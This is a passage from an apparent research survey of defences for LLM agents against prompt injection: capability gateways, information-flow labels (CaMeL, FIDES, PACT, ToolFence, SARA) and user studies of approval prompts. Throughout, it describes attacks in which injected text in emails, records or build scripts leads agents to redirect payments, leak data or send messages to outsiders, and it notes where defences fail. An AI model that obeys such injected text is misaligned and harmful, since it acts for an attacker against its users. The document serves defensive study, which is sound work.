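*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses capabilities, the remedy Hardy proposed for the original confused deputy. The agent holds no standing permission to use a tool. For every call, it submits the tool's name, the arguments and a stated purpose to a policy engine. If the engine approves, it issues a signed capability that works only for that agent, session and action, expires soon and allows a limited number of uses. A gateway in front of the tool checks the capability before passing on the call.

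In their sample policy for a bank, the agent may send money only to pay a bill or make a payment, and only if it already holds a capability to check the balance. The capability lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer. Under this policy, the engine also refuses a recipient's account number if it appears only in untrusted text, such as a transaction description written by a stranger. It accepts a recipient the user named, even if the name also appears in untrusted text.

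Much of the protection comes from the check on the recipient, because the model itself states the purpose of each call, and an agent that has obeyed an injected instruction can label its payment a bill. AgentCap's source check is a simple form of a method that other systems, such as CaMeL, FIDES and ToolFence, develop much further.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on all 949 attacks in a later version of AgentDojo and on 1,054 attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent.

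| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 69.9% |

AgentCap also lowers the share of tasks completed when there is no attack. On AgentDojo, the share fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, it fell by 3.9 and 2.0 points, respectively. The checks take less than 0.2 milliseconds, so the loss comes from refusing calls that the tasks needed.

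With GPT-4o, some of the successful attacks only changed what the agent wrote in its answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or passed a false value through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each benchmark setting once, with fixed attacks, and left tests against attackers who adapt to AgentCap for future work. The zeros for GPT-5.4 are therefore good evidence that AgentCap stops familiar attacks, but only weak evidence that it would stop someone who has studied the policy.

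They also reran Progent on the same 949 attacks with GPT-4o, restoring the two hotel attacks. Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed 59.6% of user tasks under attack, compared with AgentCap's 74.9%. Without attacks, Progent completed 68.0% and AgentCap 78.4%. Progent's generated rules often limited an argument to values that the policy model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

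AgentCap has an important advantage in this comparison because people wrote its policies, one for each of AgentDojo's four settings, after reading the descriptions of the user tasks, although they fixed the policies before running the tests. Progent's model had to write a policy for each task as it arrived. AgentCap's better result may be due as much to the policy writers' knowledge of the tasks as to the design of its capabilities.

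AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent. The score starts at 0.8, falls by 30% after each refused call or other anomaly, and recovers by 1% of the remaining distance to 1 after each normal action. A third anomaly in a row reduces the starting score to 0.27, and the agent loses all its permissions. The sample bank policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so an attacker who can't steal money could still block bill payments by triggering one refused call. Payments would then be suspended until the agent had completed 79 normal actions.

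### Who writes the policy

An enforcement point can apply a rule exactly and still allow an attack if the rule is wrong. For a single tool with a few safe values, an operator can write the rule once. A general assistant may receive thousands of different requests, and writing a policy for each by hand would take longer than doing the work. A model can write these policies quickly, but if it reads text that an attacker can influence, the attacker can try to get their own action added to the policy instead of defeating the enforcement point.

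Shi and colleagues tested injections aimed at Progent's policy model, again approving every expansion automatically. One injected message told the model to allow all tools, and another told it to permit whatever the attack needed. A third method searched automatically for text that worked. The attack success rate rose only slightly. That is encouraging, but the test covered only three kinds of attack, and the outcome still depends on a model's resistance to injection, which the enforcement point was supposed to make unnecessary.

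One defense is to write the policy before the model reads anything untrusted. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that does this for coding agents. Before seeing the repository or any tool output, a model predicts which permissions the task will need, and the surrounding program makes that prediction the upper limit on the agent's permissions. The agent can later give some of these permissions to sub-agents. Zhou and Zhang describe another system, Conseca, that also derives its policy from context the designer has marked as trusted.

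A fixed initial policy can't account for anything the agent discovers later. Under such a policy, Progent's agent could find Alice's email but could not carry out the tasks on the list. The designer could allow reading emails and sending Slack messages from the start, but that policy would be broader than many tasks require.

It can also be hard to keep untrusted content out of the trusted text. Zhu and colleagues trust a user's intentions but not everything in the user's prompt, because people paste in web pages and messages from others. In the online shop, the customer's complaint is nearly the whole task. The shop could take the customer number from its own records, as it does the refund limit. The complaint would then influence the assistant's actions without changing its permissions. This works for refunds because the shop knows in advance which fields matter. It would be much harder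 for an assistant that handles any request an employee makes.

A second reply is to have the operator write the lists, as AgentCap does and as Mellafe Zuvic requires for ScopeGate. But someone has to keep the lists current, and people make mistakes that leave them too strict or too permissive. AgentCap includes a program that looks for conflicts between rules, and in a customer-service policy with only eight capabilities, it found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because one rule required a capability that another forbade the agent to hold at the same time. Some of the successful attacks relied on arguments that had mistakenly been left unprotected.

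Even a correct list of permissions can omit a necessary condition. In a pilot for *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, the researchers themselves specified the permitted actions and resources for each task. The agent still made the same legitimate payment twice because the policy did not limit how many times it could pay.

A third reply is Progent's rule about shrinking permissions, which lets a model read untrusted text and propose changes but not add permissions without approval. This limits the damage from a corrupted policy model to what the last approved policy allowed, though it doesn't ensure that the model removes the right permissions. In the example with Alice's list, P₂ lets the agent send Slack messages to anyone. If injected text caused the policy model to restrict messages to "eve" instead of "alice", the new policy would allow fewer calls than P₂, so the solver would accept it.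 The agent could then send the summary to Eve and to nobody else. A careful approver would have prevented this by refusing to allow messages to everyone in P₂.

Refusing all expansions avoids that decision but stops tasks that depend on new information. Having a person review each expansion lets those tasks continue, provided the person can tell a necessary expansion from a malicious one.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes to reduce the number of these decisions without leaving them to the model. An owner sets an outer limit in advance, and the agent can borrow permissions within it for a short time. Each loan uses up part of a budget that refills slowly, and the price rises as the agent comes closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. If φ is the fraction of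 the combination that the session has already acquired, the price is multiplied by

1 / (1 − φ).

The multiplier is 1.5 after one of the three and 3 after two, and the system refuses the third outright. Giving a permission back does not lower φ, because the model may still retain what it read. An injected instruction could raise the agent's spending but not the owner's limit. The instruction could also use up the budget and leave the user's own task without the permissions it needs. The proposal lists this among the attacks that still need study.

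## Experiments that track where the data in a tool call came from

Rules on tool calls can miss an attack that uses a permitted tool for the attacker's benefit. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. A message from someone else tells the agent to use a different account. The agent still makes a single $100 payment with the payment tool, so limits on tools, amounts and the number of payments all allow it. A list of approved recipients would catch the change, but only if someone had already listed every legitimate payee.

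The legitimate payment and the hijacked one differ only in where the account number came from, so a check needs the number's source to distinguish them. That information was missing when a stranger's email steered the invoice assistant.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to values and uses them to decide what a program may do with each value. Researchers developed it for conventional software in the 1970s and 1980s. At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents. In their scheme, an integrity label marks a value as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When a program combines values x and y, the result xy gets the more cautious label of each kind:

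xy is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's message and her own note on prices, and to email the summary to the accounts office. The message is untrusted, and the employee, the accounts office and the supplier may read it. The note is trusted, but only the employee and the accounts office may read it. The summary draws on both, so it is untrusted, and only the employee and the accounts office may read it.

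The rule for the send-mail tool is that the recipient's address must be trusted and the recipient must be allowed to read the body.

| Recipient | Source of the address | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts office | The employee's request | Sent |
| An address given in the supplier's message | The message | Refused because the address is untrusted |
| The supplier | The employee's request | Refused because the supplier may not read the note |

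The rule allows untrusted text in the body because the assistant could not otherwise summarise outside mail. It blocks the address in the message, whether it belongs to the supplier's billing department or a thief, because the label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. In a worked example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a model correctly extracts the sender's address from an email that also contains an injection, and the address keeps its untrusted label.

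The decision to send mail needs a label too. If the model choosing the tools has read the supplier's message, that message may have influenced its next call. Costa and colleagues cautiously assume that everything a model has read affects what it writes. Under that assumption, once an agent reads one stranger's email, it can't take any action that requires a trusted decision for the rest of the task. CaMeL and FIDES, the two best-known systems of this kind, avoid this restriction by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the tools.

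### CaMeL: a plan written before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For a simpler version of the supplier task, without the note, the program might be:

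```
message = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", message)
send_email(to="accounts office", body=summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program. At the second line it passes the message to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. Injected text in the message can change the summary, but it can't add a line to the program. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call it runs a policy, a short Python function that can examine each argument and its labels. For example, one policy for AgentDojo lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from the user.

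Without the labels, an injection can leak private data even when the program is fixed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked example in which a two-model agent with access to private notes answers an email. An injection gets the quarantined model to quote the notes in its answer, and the program sends that answer as planned. With labels, the answer counts as private because one of its inputs was private, so the interpreter blocks the message whatever the quarantined model writes. The refusal can still leak information if the attacker sees the arguments of the blocked call, but revealing only which tool was refused is harmless.

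In early AgentDojo tests, CaMeL resisted attacks much better than tool filtering or marking outside text did. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss of utility as "a comparatively modest utility cost", but later runs suggest a larger one. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49. At least 17 of the others failed because CaMeL's policies blocked them, and another 22 failed because the model's program didn't do what the user had asked.

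Nikolaou and colleagues also extended CaMeL to check a program before it runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, traces every path through the program and rejects the program if, for example, an untrusted address could reach the send-mail tool. The model can then repair the program before any tool runs. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring an agent to confirm which computer is infected before disconnecting it. But some labels depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeLoT fully reproduced only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. It leaves the rest to the interpreter.

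Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so the researchers first had to add a description of each output's format.

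They also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent instructs another. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained an instruction to email them to an outsider. The instruction changed neither that agent's plan nor the coordinating agent's. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent planned two messages, one to Julie and one to the outsider.

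Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Data keeps its labels, and the receiving agent's planner never sees it. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each model in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 points.

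These runs used CaMeL without policies on data, so they test the fixed plan but not the check on recipients. The attacks were also weak against new models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this is not evidence of general robustness.

### FIDES: a planner that handles sealed values

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, uses a planning model that works step by step like an ordinary agent, so it doesn't need a complete program in advance. Unlike in an ordinary agent, the surrounding program replaces each untrusted part of a tool's result with the name of a variable. The planner can see that an email has arrived and pass its text to another tool by name, without reading it. The program inserts the real text when the call runs. The planner's own decisions therefore stay trusted.

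The planner can call an isolated model to write a summary, which goes into another variable. It can also read a variable's contents itself, but its later decisions then count as untrusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks. Tool Filter, in which a model discards the tools a task doesn't seem to need, let 20 through, and FIDES let 21 through with its policy checks off. With the checks on, AgentDojo still scored three attacks as successful, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real violation. Hiding text from the planner thus did about as well as filtering its tools, and the policy checks at the tool call stopped the remaining attacks.

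Under the same checks, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. But averaged over AgentDojo's four settings, GPT-4o completed about 84% of tasks with no protection and 50% with FIDES and its checks.

Costa and colleagues labeled a type of data untrusted if at least one attack in the AgentDojo benchmark used it, a shortcut unavailable in real deployments. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if any transaction looked suspicious. The planner noticed a large amount, which was labeled trusted, and changed the password without reading the transaction's untrusted description. FIDES correctly allowed this under its labels. But on a real account, a stranger who sends money also chooses the amount, so the amount might not deserve its trusted label.

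### Rules for each argument

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, base the rule on what an argument does. Their system, PACT, gives every argument one of six roles:

- a target, such as a recipient or web address
- a command to run
- a credential
- content, such as the body of an email
- a selector, which picks out an object
- a control, which changes how the tool behaves

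Under PACT, a web page may supply content for a tool call, but not a target, command or credential. When PACT combines values, it lists every source and gives the result the lowest trust level among them, so passing an address through several tools can't erase the record of where it came from.

CaMeL and FIDES can both check individual arguments, although Fan and colleagues present them as judging a whole call at once. CaMeL's password policy examines a single argument, and FIDES can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message. PACT mainly adds a standard set of roles that software can assign to new tools automatically.

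With correct labels supplied by hand, PACT made the right decision in all 17 test scenarios. Removing the roles reduced the share of legitimate tasks it completed in a controlled test from 100% to 40%. Removing tracking across steps reduced the share of attacks it stopped from 100% to 80%.

On AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini completed 59.8% of tasks with no defense, 46.4% with PACT and 30.9% with Fan and colleagues' own version of CaMeL. PACT and CaMeL both stopped all 27 attacks, but 24 of those also failed against the undefended model. Even if the 27 attacks were independent, stopping all of them would be consistent with a true attack success rate as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

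Errors in the automatic labels are a more serious limitation. On 20 real MCP tools, PACT's software assigned the correct role to 87.1% of arguments and the correct provenance to 77.4%. PACT defaults to the more restrictive option in uncertain cases, so many errors only block legitimate work. But its guarantee holds only if no untrusted value receives a trusted label.

### ToolFence: named sources and a limited number of uses

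ToolFence can allow the payment in Li, Cao and Xiao's example, which a simple division into trusted and untrusted data would block because the account number comes from a document. Before the agent starts, a language model given only the user's request and reviewed tool descriptions writes a set of permissions. Each permission lists a tool, its effect, how many times the agent may use it and where each sensitive argument may come from. For example, an argument might have to match a value in the request, or come from a particular field that a particular tool returned during the task.

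To pay the bill, the agent must take the recipient from the file the user named. If it proposes an account number from another message, the check fails. The checking program uses no language model. The permission allows only one payment, which the program reserves in the same step as the check, so a repeat of the payment fails too. This permission is looser than a ban on untrusted recipients, because anyone who can edit the bill can still choose who gets paid.

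Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. The table gives attack success rates with the model Qwen3-max.

| Benchmark | Main attack route | No defence | Tool Filter | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text in tool results | 21.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 10.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2% | 15.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
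| AgentLAB | Text spread over many steps | 76.3% | 40.4% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

Without attacks, the agent completed 64.3% of AgentDojo tasks with ToolFence, compared with 66.3% with no defense, 48.3% with Tool Filter and 43.1% with CaMeL. On 200 AgentDojo cases, the average run took 6.3 seconds with no defense, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL.

Tracking where data came from has the clearest advantage over plain tool rules when an attack keeps the permitted tool and changes an argument. Li and colleagues separated 85 such AgentDojo cases from 524 in which the attacker needed a different tool. Tool Filter did noticeably worse on the 85, while ToolFence's attack success rate stayed near zero on both groups. On ASB with the model Llama 3.3 70B, removing the checks on arguments raised ToolFence's attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0% and hardly increased the number of tasks the agent completed.

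Another test shows how much such results depend on the mix of attacks. Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorized calls and added one kind of restriction at a time. Limiting the tool stopped 31, and checking the source of each argument stopped 23 more. Checking the stage of the task and the number of uses each stopped another 113, largely because the researchers had added calls made at the wrong stage and repeated calls. Five calls passed every check, all from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. If an attacker has already deceived the user, the system gives the false value its most trusted label because it came from the user.

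### Influence without authority

A legitimate task often needs a value that nobody knew at the start. In one example from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to take the file's identifier from a search result, which might also include a request to send a copy to someone else. Both influence the agent's actions, but the identifier only helps it use permission the user has given, while following the request would require a new permission. Zhou and Zhang therefore distinguish between informing a decision and authorizing it.

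SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, records what the user's request permits separately from what tool results propose. A model first turns the request into a list of permitted effects. Another model reads each tool result in isolation and reports whether it urges an action. If it does, SARA records the action and any proposed argument values, without removing the text or treating it as malicious. From then on, every call with an outside effect must fit the user's request, follow from earlier successful calls and have an acceptable source for each argument.

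SARA treats an address listed as contact information as ordinary data. If a message contains an instruction to forward a report to that address, SARA marks the address as a recipient proposed by an outsider. The mark stays even if the agent later finds the same address in a contact search. Only the user's request can then justify sending anything there.

The tests used AgentDojo and *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks in which the agent must sometimes follow helpful instructions from third parties. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

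| Benchmark and model | No defence | Tool Filter | CaMeL | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8%, 72.5% | 2.0%, 66.7% | 0.1%, 40.9% | 0.1%, 66.7% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.3%, 87.7% | 1.6%, 39.5% | 0.3%, 71.7% | 0.6%, 81.2% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 16.1%, 65.0% | 1.8%, 44.2% | 0.1%, 25.3% | 0.2%, 56.0% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.9%, 79.0% | 1.1%, 24.4% | 0.2%, 49.4% | 0.6%, 67.1% |

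SARA completed at least as many tasks as Tool Filter in every setting and let fewer attacks through. CaMeL was slightly more secure in three of the four settings but completed far fewer tasks. These scores can be compared only within one study, because Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the same Gemini model at 22.7% on AgentDojo with no defence, compared with 87.7% here.

With GPT-4o-mini, removing SARA's final check on arguments raised the attack success rate to 2.5% on AgentDojo and 2.7% on AgentDyn, so checking only the goal and the sequence of calls let more attacks through. Removing the record of successful calls didn't help attackers, but the task completion rate under attack fell by 10 to 13 percentage points because the agent could no longer justify values such as file identifiers. SARA also roughly doubled the amount of text the models processed.

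SARA relies on the judgment of language models, so it can't offer CaMeL's kind of guarantee. Its full checks begin only after the isolated model has found text that urges an action. A false fact with no instruction attached, like those in Choi and colleagues' attacks, might never trigger them. SARA's experiments used four fixed styles of injection, and ToolFence's AgentDojo attacks were also fixed templates. Neither study tested an attacker who revises the text after each refusal.

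### What strict tracking costs

Some tasks require the agent to act on the contents of a document. An employee might ask an agent to read a bill and pay it, or to log in to a website that emails a code with instructions for entering it. Costa and colleagues found that the next step depended on the data in about 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks, but only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks. Strict tracking would therefore interfere much less with an agent that summarizes a company's mail than with one that pays its bills.

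The same tasks are also the most exposed to attack. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the decision to the content. *AgentDyn* evaluated ten defences on open-ended tasks and found that almost all either were too insecure or blocked too much legitimate work.

Labels also spread when data is combined. The result is only as trusted as its least trusted source, so a single untrusted sentence makes a whole report untrusted. When Costa and colleagues applied policy checks to an ordinary agent that read everything directly, it completed 37.5% of banking tasks, down from 98.8%, and 20.0% of Slack tasks, down from 93.3%. More precise labels would help. Costa and colleagues point to research on a method that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone.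 The new answer can carry a less restrictive label, as long as the method hasn't missed an influential message.

Designers therefore add exceptions, and an attacker can aim for those. FIDES allows an isolated model to answer a question about untrusted text with only yes or no, and a policy may let the planner act on the answer. One bit leaves no room for an injected instruction, but it can be the bit that matters. If the question is whether the department head approved a refund, a forged email needs only to produce a yes. Small answers also add up, since 20 of them can distinguish about a million possibilities. A policy that accepts each one separately would miss this unless it also limited the total. (Costa and colleagues didn't include restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests.)

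ToolFence lets a separate reviewer model approve permissions missing from the original set. On ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, removing the reviewer barely changed the attack success rate but reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. On AgentLAB, however, attackers spread their instructions over several records so that a harmful step looked like a necessary part of the work, and the reviewer sometimes approved permissions that were too broad.

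None of these systems can ensure that an answer is true. In the supplier example, the message might contain a false notice that the supplier's bank details have changed. The assistant sends its summary to the right office, and the rule allows untrusted text in the body, but the accounts office may then pay a thief. Costa and colleagues note that an injected email could also make the summary empty. Requiring a trusted body would prevent both problems, but the assistant could then never summarise outside mail. A less drastic option would be to keep the labels on the summary after it leaves the agent, so the accounts office could see which statements came from the supplier's message and confirm the new bank details by phone.

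## Studies of people granting and approving permissions

Many of the systems described so far leave some decisions to a person. Progent requires user approval before a policy expands, MiniScope requires it before adding a scope, and a careful accounts office phones the supplier about new bank details. These designs work only if the person looks at the request and refuses a bad one.

### Why most products ask the user

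*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve actions as they came up, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accepted written rules. None relied on a model to check each action against the user's original request, although researchers have often proposed this.

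Wang and colleagues think the companies are right to involve people. A user who asks an agent to "fix this bug" hasn't said which files it may touch, and no model can recover a preference the user never stated. Injected text might also mislead a model that guards another model, whereas a rule such as "read only the files in this project" needs no interpretation.

Their count has been out of date since August 2026, when Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a model checks risky actions against what the user asked for. The earlier popularity of approval prompts shows that companies found them practical, which is weak evidence that they work.

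Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The agents mostly either asked the user often or relied on a model's review that the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve one in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings.

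The settings did not always do what their names suggested. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking when it was set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw access to a folder within the app for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, and when they reopened an old session, it still had that access.

### What an approval has to cover

An approval authorizes only what the person agreed to. In the online shop's case, "Allow refund?" does not state the amount, the customer or the number of payments. A prompt such as "Refund $60 to customer 4182, once, before 17:00 today" specifies the action, its arguments, its destination and the time limit. An enforcement point then has to hold the agent to those terms.

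Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP that ties the user's approval to a standard description of the operation. A separate program holds the credentials and runs only an operation that matches that description. If the agent changes the recipient after the user approves, the operation no longer matches and does not run.

The period matters because an agent may act long after it asks. While a message waits in a queue, the contact's address can change or the user can withdraw approval. Withdrawing approval after a payment request times out prevents another attempt but doesn't show whether the first one went through.

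Even an exact description may leave out what the person needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Injected text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, but the file contains the raw rows that the user said not to send.

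Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer saw one version and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. The fullest version quoted the user's restriction, gave the exact transfer and stated the combined effect in one sentence, with links to the recorded events behind it. A separate monitor supplied these facts, so the prompt did not rely on what the agent reported.

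| What the volunteer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

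Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two versions. Half the requests in the study were harmful, so people may be less alert in ordinary use, where attacks are rare.

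The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In a separate test with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced harmful outcomes from 52 to 6 out of 120 attacked runs. Completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120.

### Effects beyond the approved call

An approval prompt can describe a command accurately but omit what the command will cause to run. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of "npm run build", which runs whatever build script a project contains. That script might only process local files, or it might download something from the internet. The user sees the same request in both cases, so anyone who can change the script can change what the approval permits without altering the request.

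Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval requests with what happened when the commands ran. They looked for six broad kinds of effect, such as changing files or using the network. Forty requests omitted at least one kind that occurred. General knowledge of what such commands do would have reduced that number to 17, and reading the project's files beforehand would have reduced it to 13.

Only 11 of the 111 cases came from public software projects, and the rest used test material the researchers had prepared. The researchers could not fully document the link between a granted approval and the effect the request left out for any of the 40 incomplete requests. The figures are good evidence that requests omit effects, but they don't show how often this has misled a user.

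Zhang and colleagues prove that no rule can separate a safe run from a harmful one when both look the same, a limit like the one Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found for forged claims. The system must either have more information for the decision or limit what the command can do.

Supplying that information leads to more approval prompts. In 17 test workflows, Zhang and colleagues predicted the effects from project files before running anything, which cut the number of unmentioned effects from 10 to 3. But their policy then required another approval in 17 of 18 cases. A version that required approval only for newly predicted effects led to 7 further approvals, but missed two of the seven cases in which the command did more than its name implied. For a build that should need no network, blocking network access would make approval for it unnecessary.

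### How often people agree, and what they notice

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, so they don't agree to everything it proposes.

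Planting a harmful request is a better test. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the idea that repeated prompts wear people down. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue explains only part of their failure to refuse them.

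Testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%, which gives a rough estimate of what a person adds to the classifier. People may take more care with their own projects than in a paid exercise. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it used the study to justify changing its product's default.

Many users were already avoiding the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

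People also miss problems when they have time to inspect an agent's work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people recruited on the research site Prolific three tasks each, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. They worked with AI assistants that had been compromised, for example by text hidden in a CV. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% later reported noticing anything unusual. The share rose to 20.0% with a constant reminder and 25.0% when an alert interrupted them at a suspicious answer.

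Technical professionals did slightly worse than others under all three kinds of warning, but the groups were too small to show that expertise makes people less vigilant. The paper also reports the sizes of the three warning groups inconsistently, as about 100 people each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. Participants judged an assistant's work rather than approving individual calls, so the study shows how much people miss but doesn't directly test approval prompts.

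### Rules that users set in advance

If people are poor at judging requests one by one, they might do better by deciding once, in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. The assigned tasks required eleven of these actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the tasks.

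Participants in one group reviewed every action themselves. In another group, a model approved eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven unwanted ones. The third group, which did worst, first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

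| How permissions worked | Participants | Unwanted actions blocked | Unwanted actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model refers some actions | 44 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. "Allow" rules let through only 15 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Setting rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but it did not reliably reduce total time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

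After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group still differed reliably from the group that approved everything, but not from the model-assisted group. Yan added some participants to the rules group only, after the initial random assignment, though the original sample gave similar results. The study can't show why people who had set rules approved more. They may have felt that choosing "ask" had already made them careful.

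Broad categories were part of the problem, since "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information, even though no task required it and "never" would not have blocked any task.

Narrower rules may be easier to commit to. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, which lets someone approve future actions within a stated limit, such as email only to addresses at one company. In its study, 16 people used both ConLeash and a system whose "Always Allow" covered a whole tool. They chose the limited "Always Allow" 3.5 times as often as the tool-wide one, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. These results are encouraging, but the sample is very small, and they mainly show that people will accept narrow permissions.

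### Predicting what a person would allow

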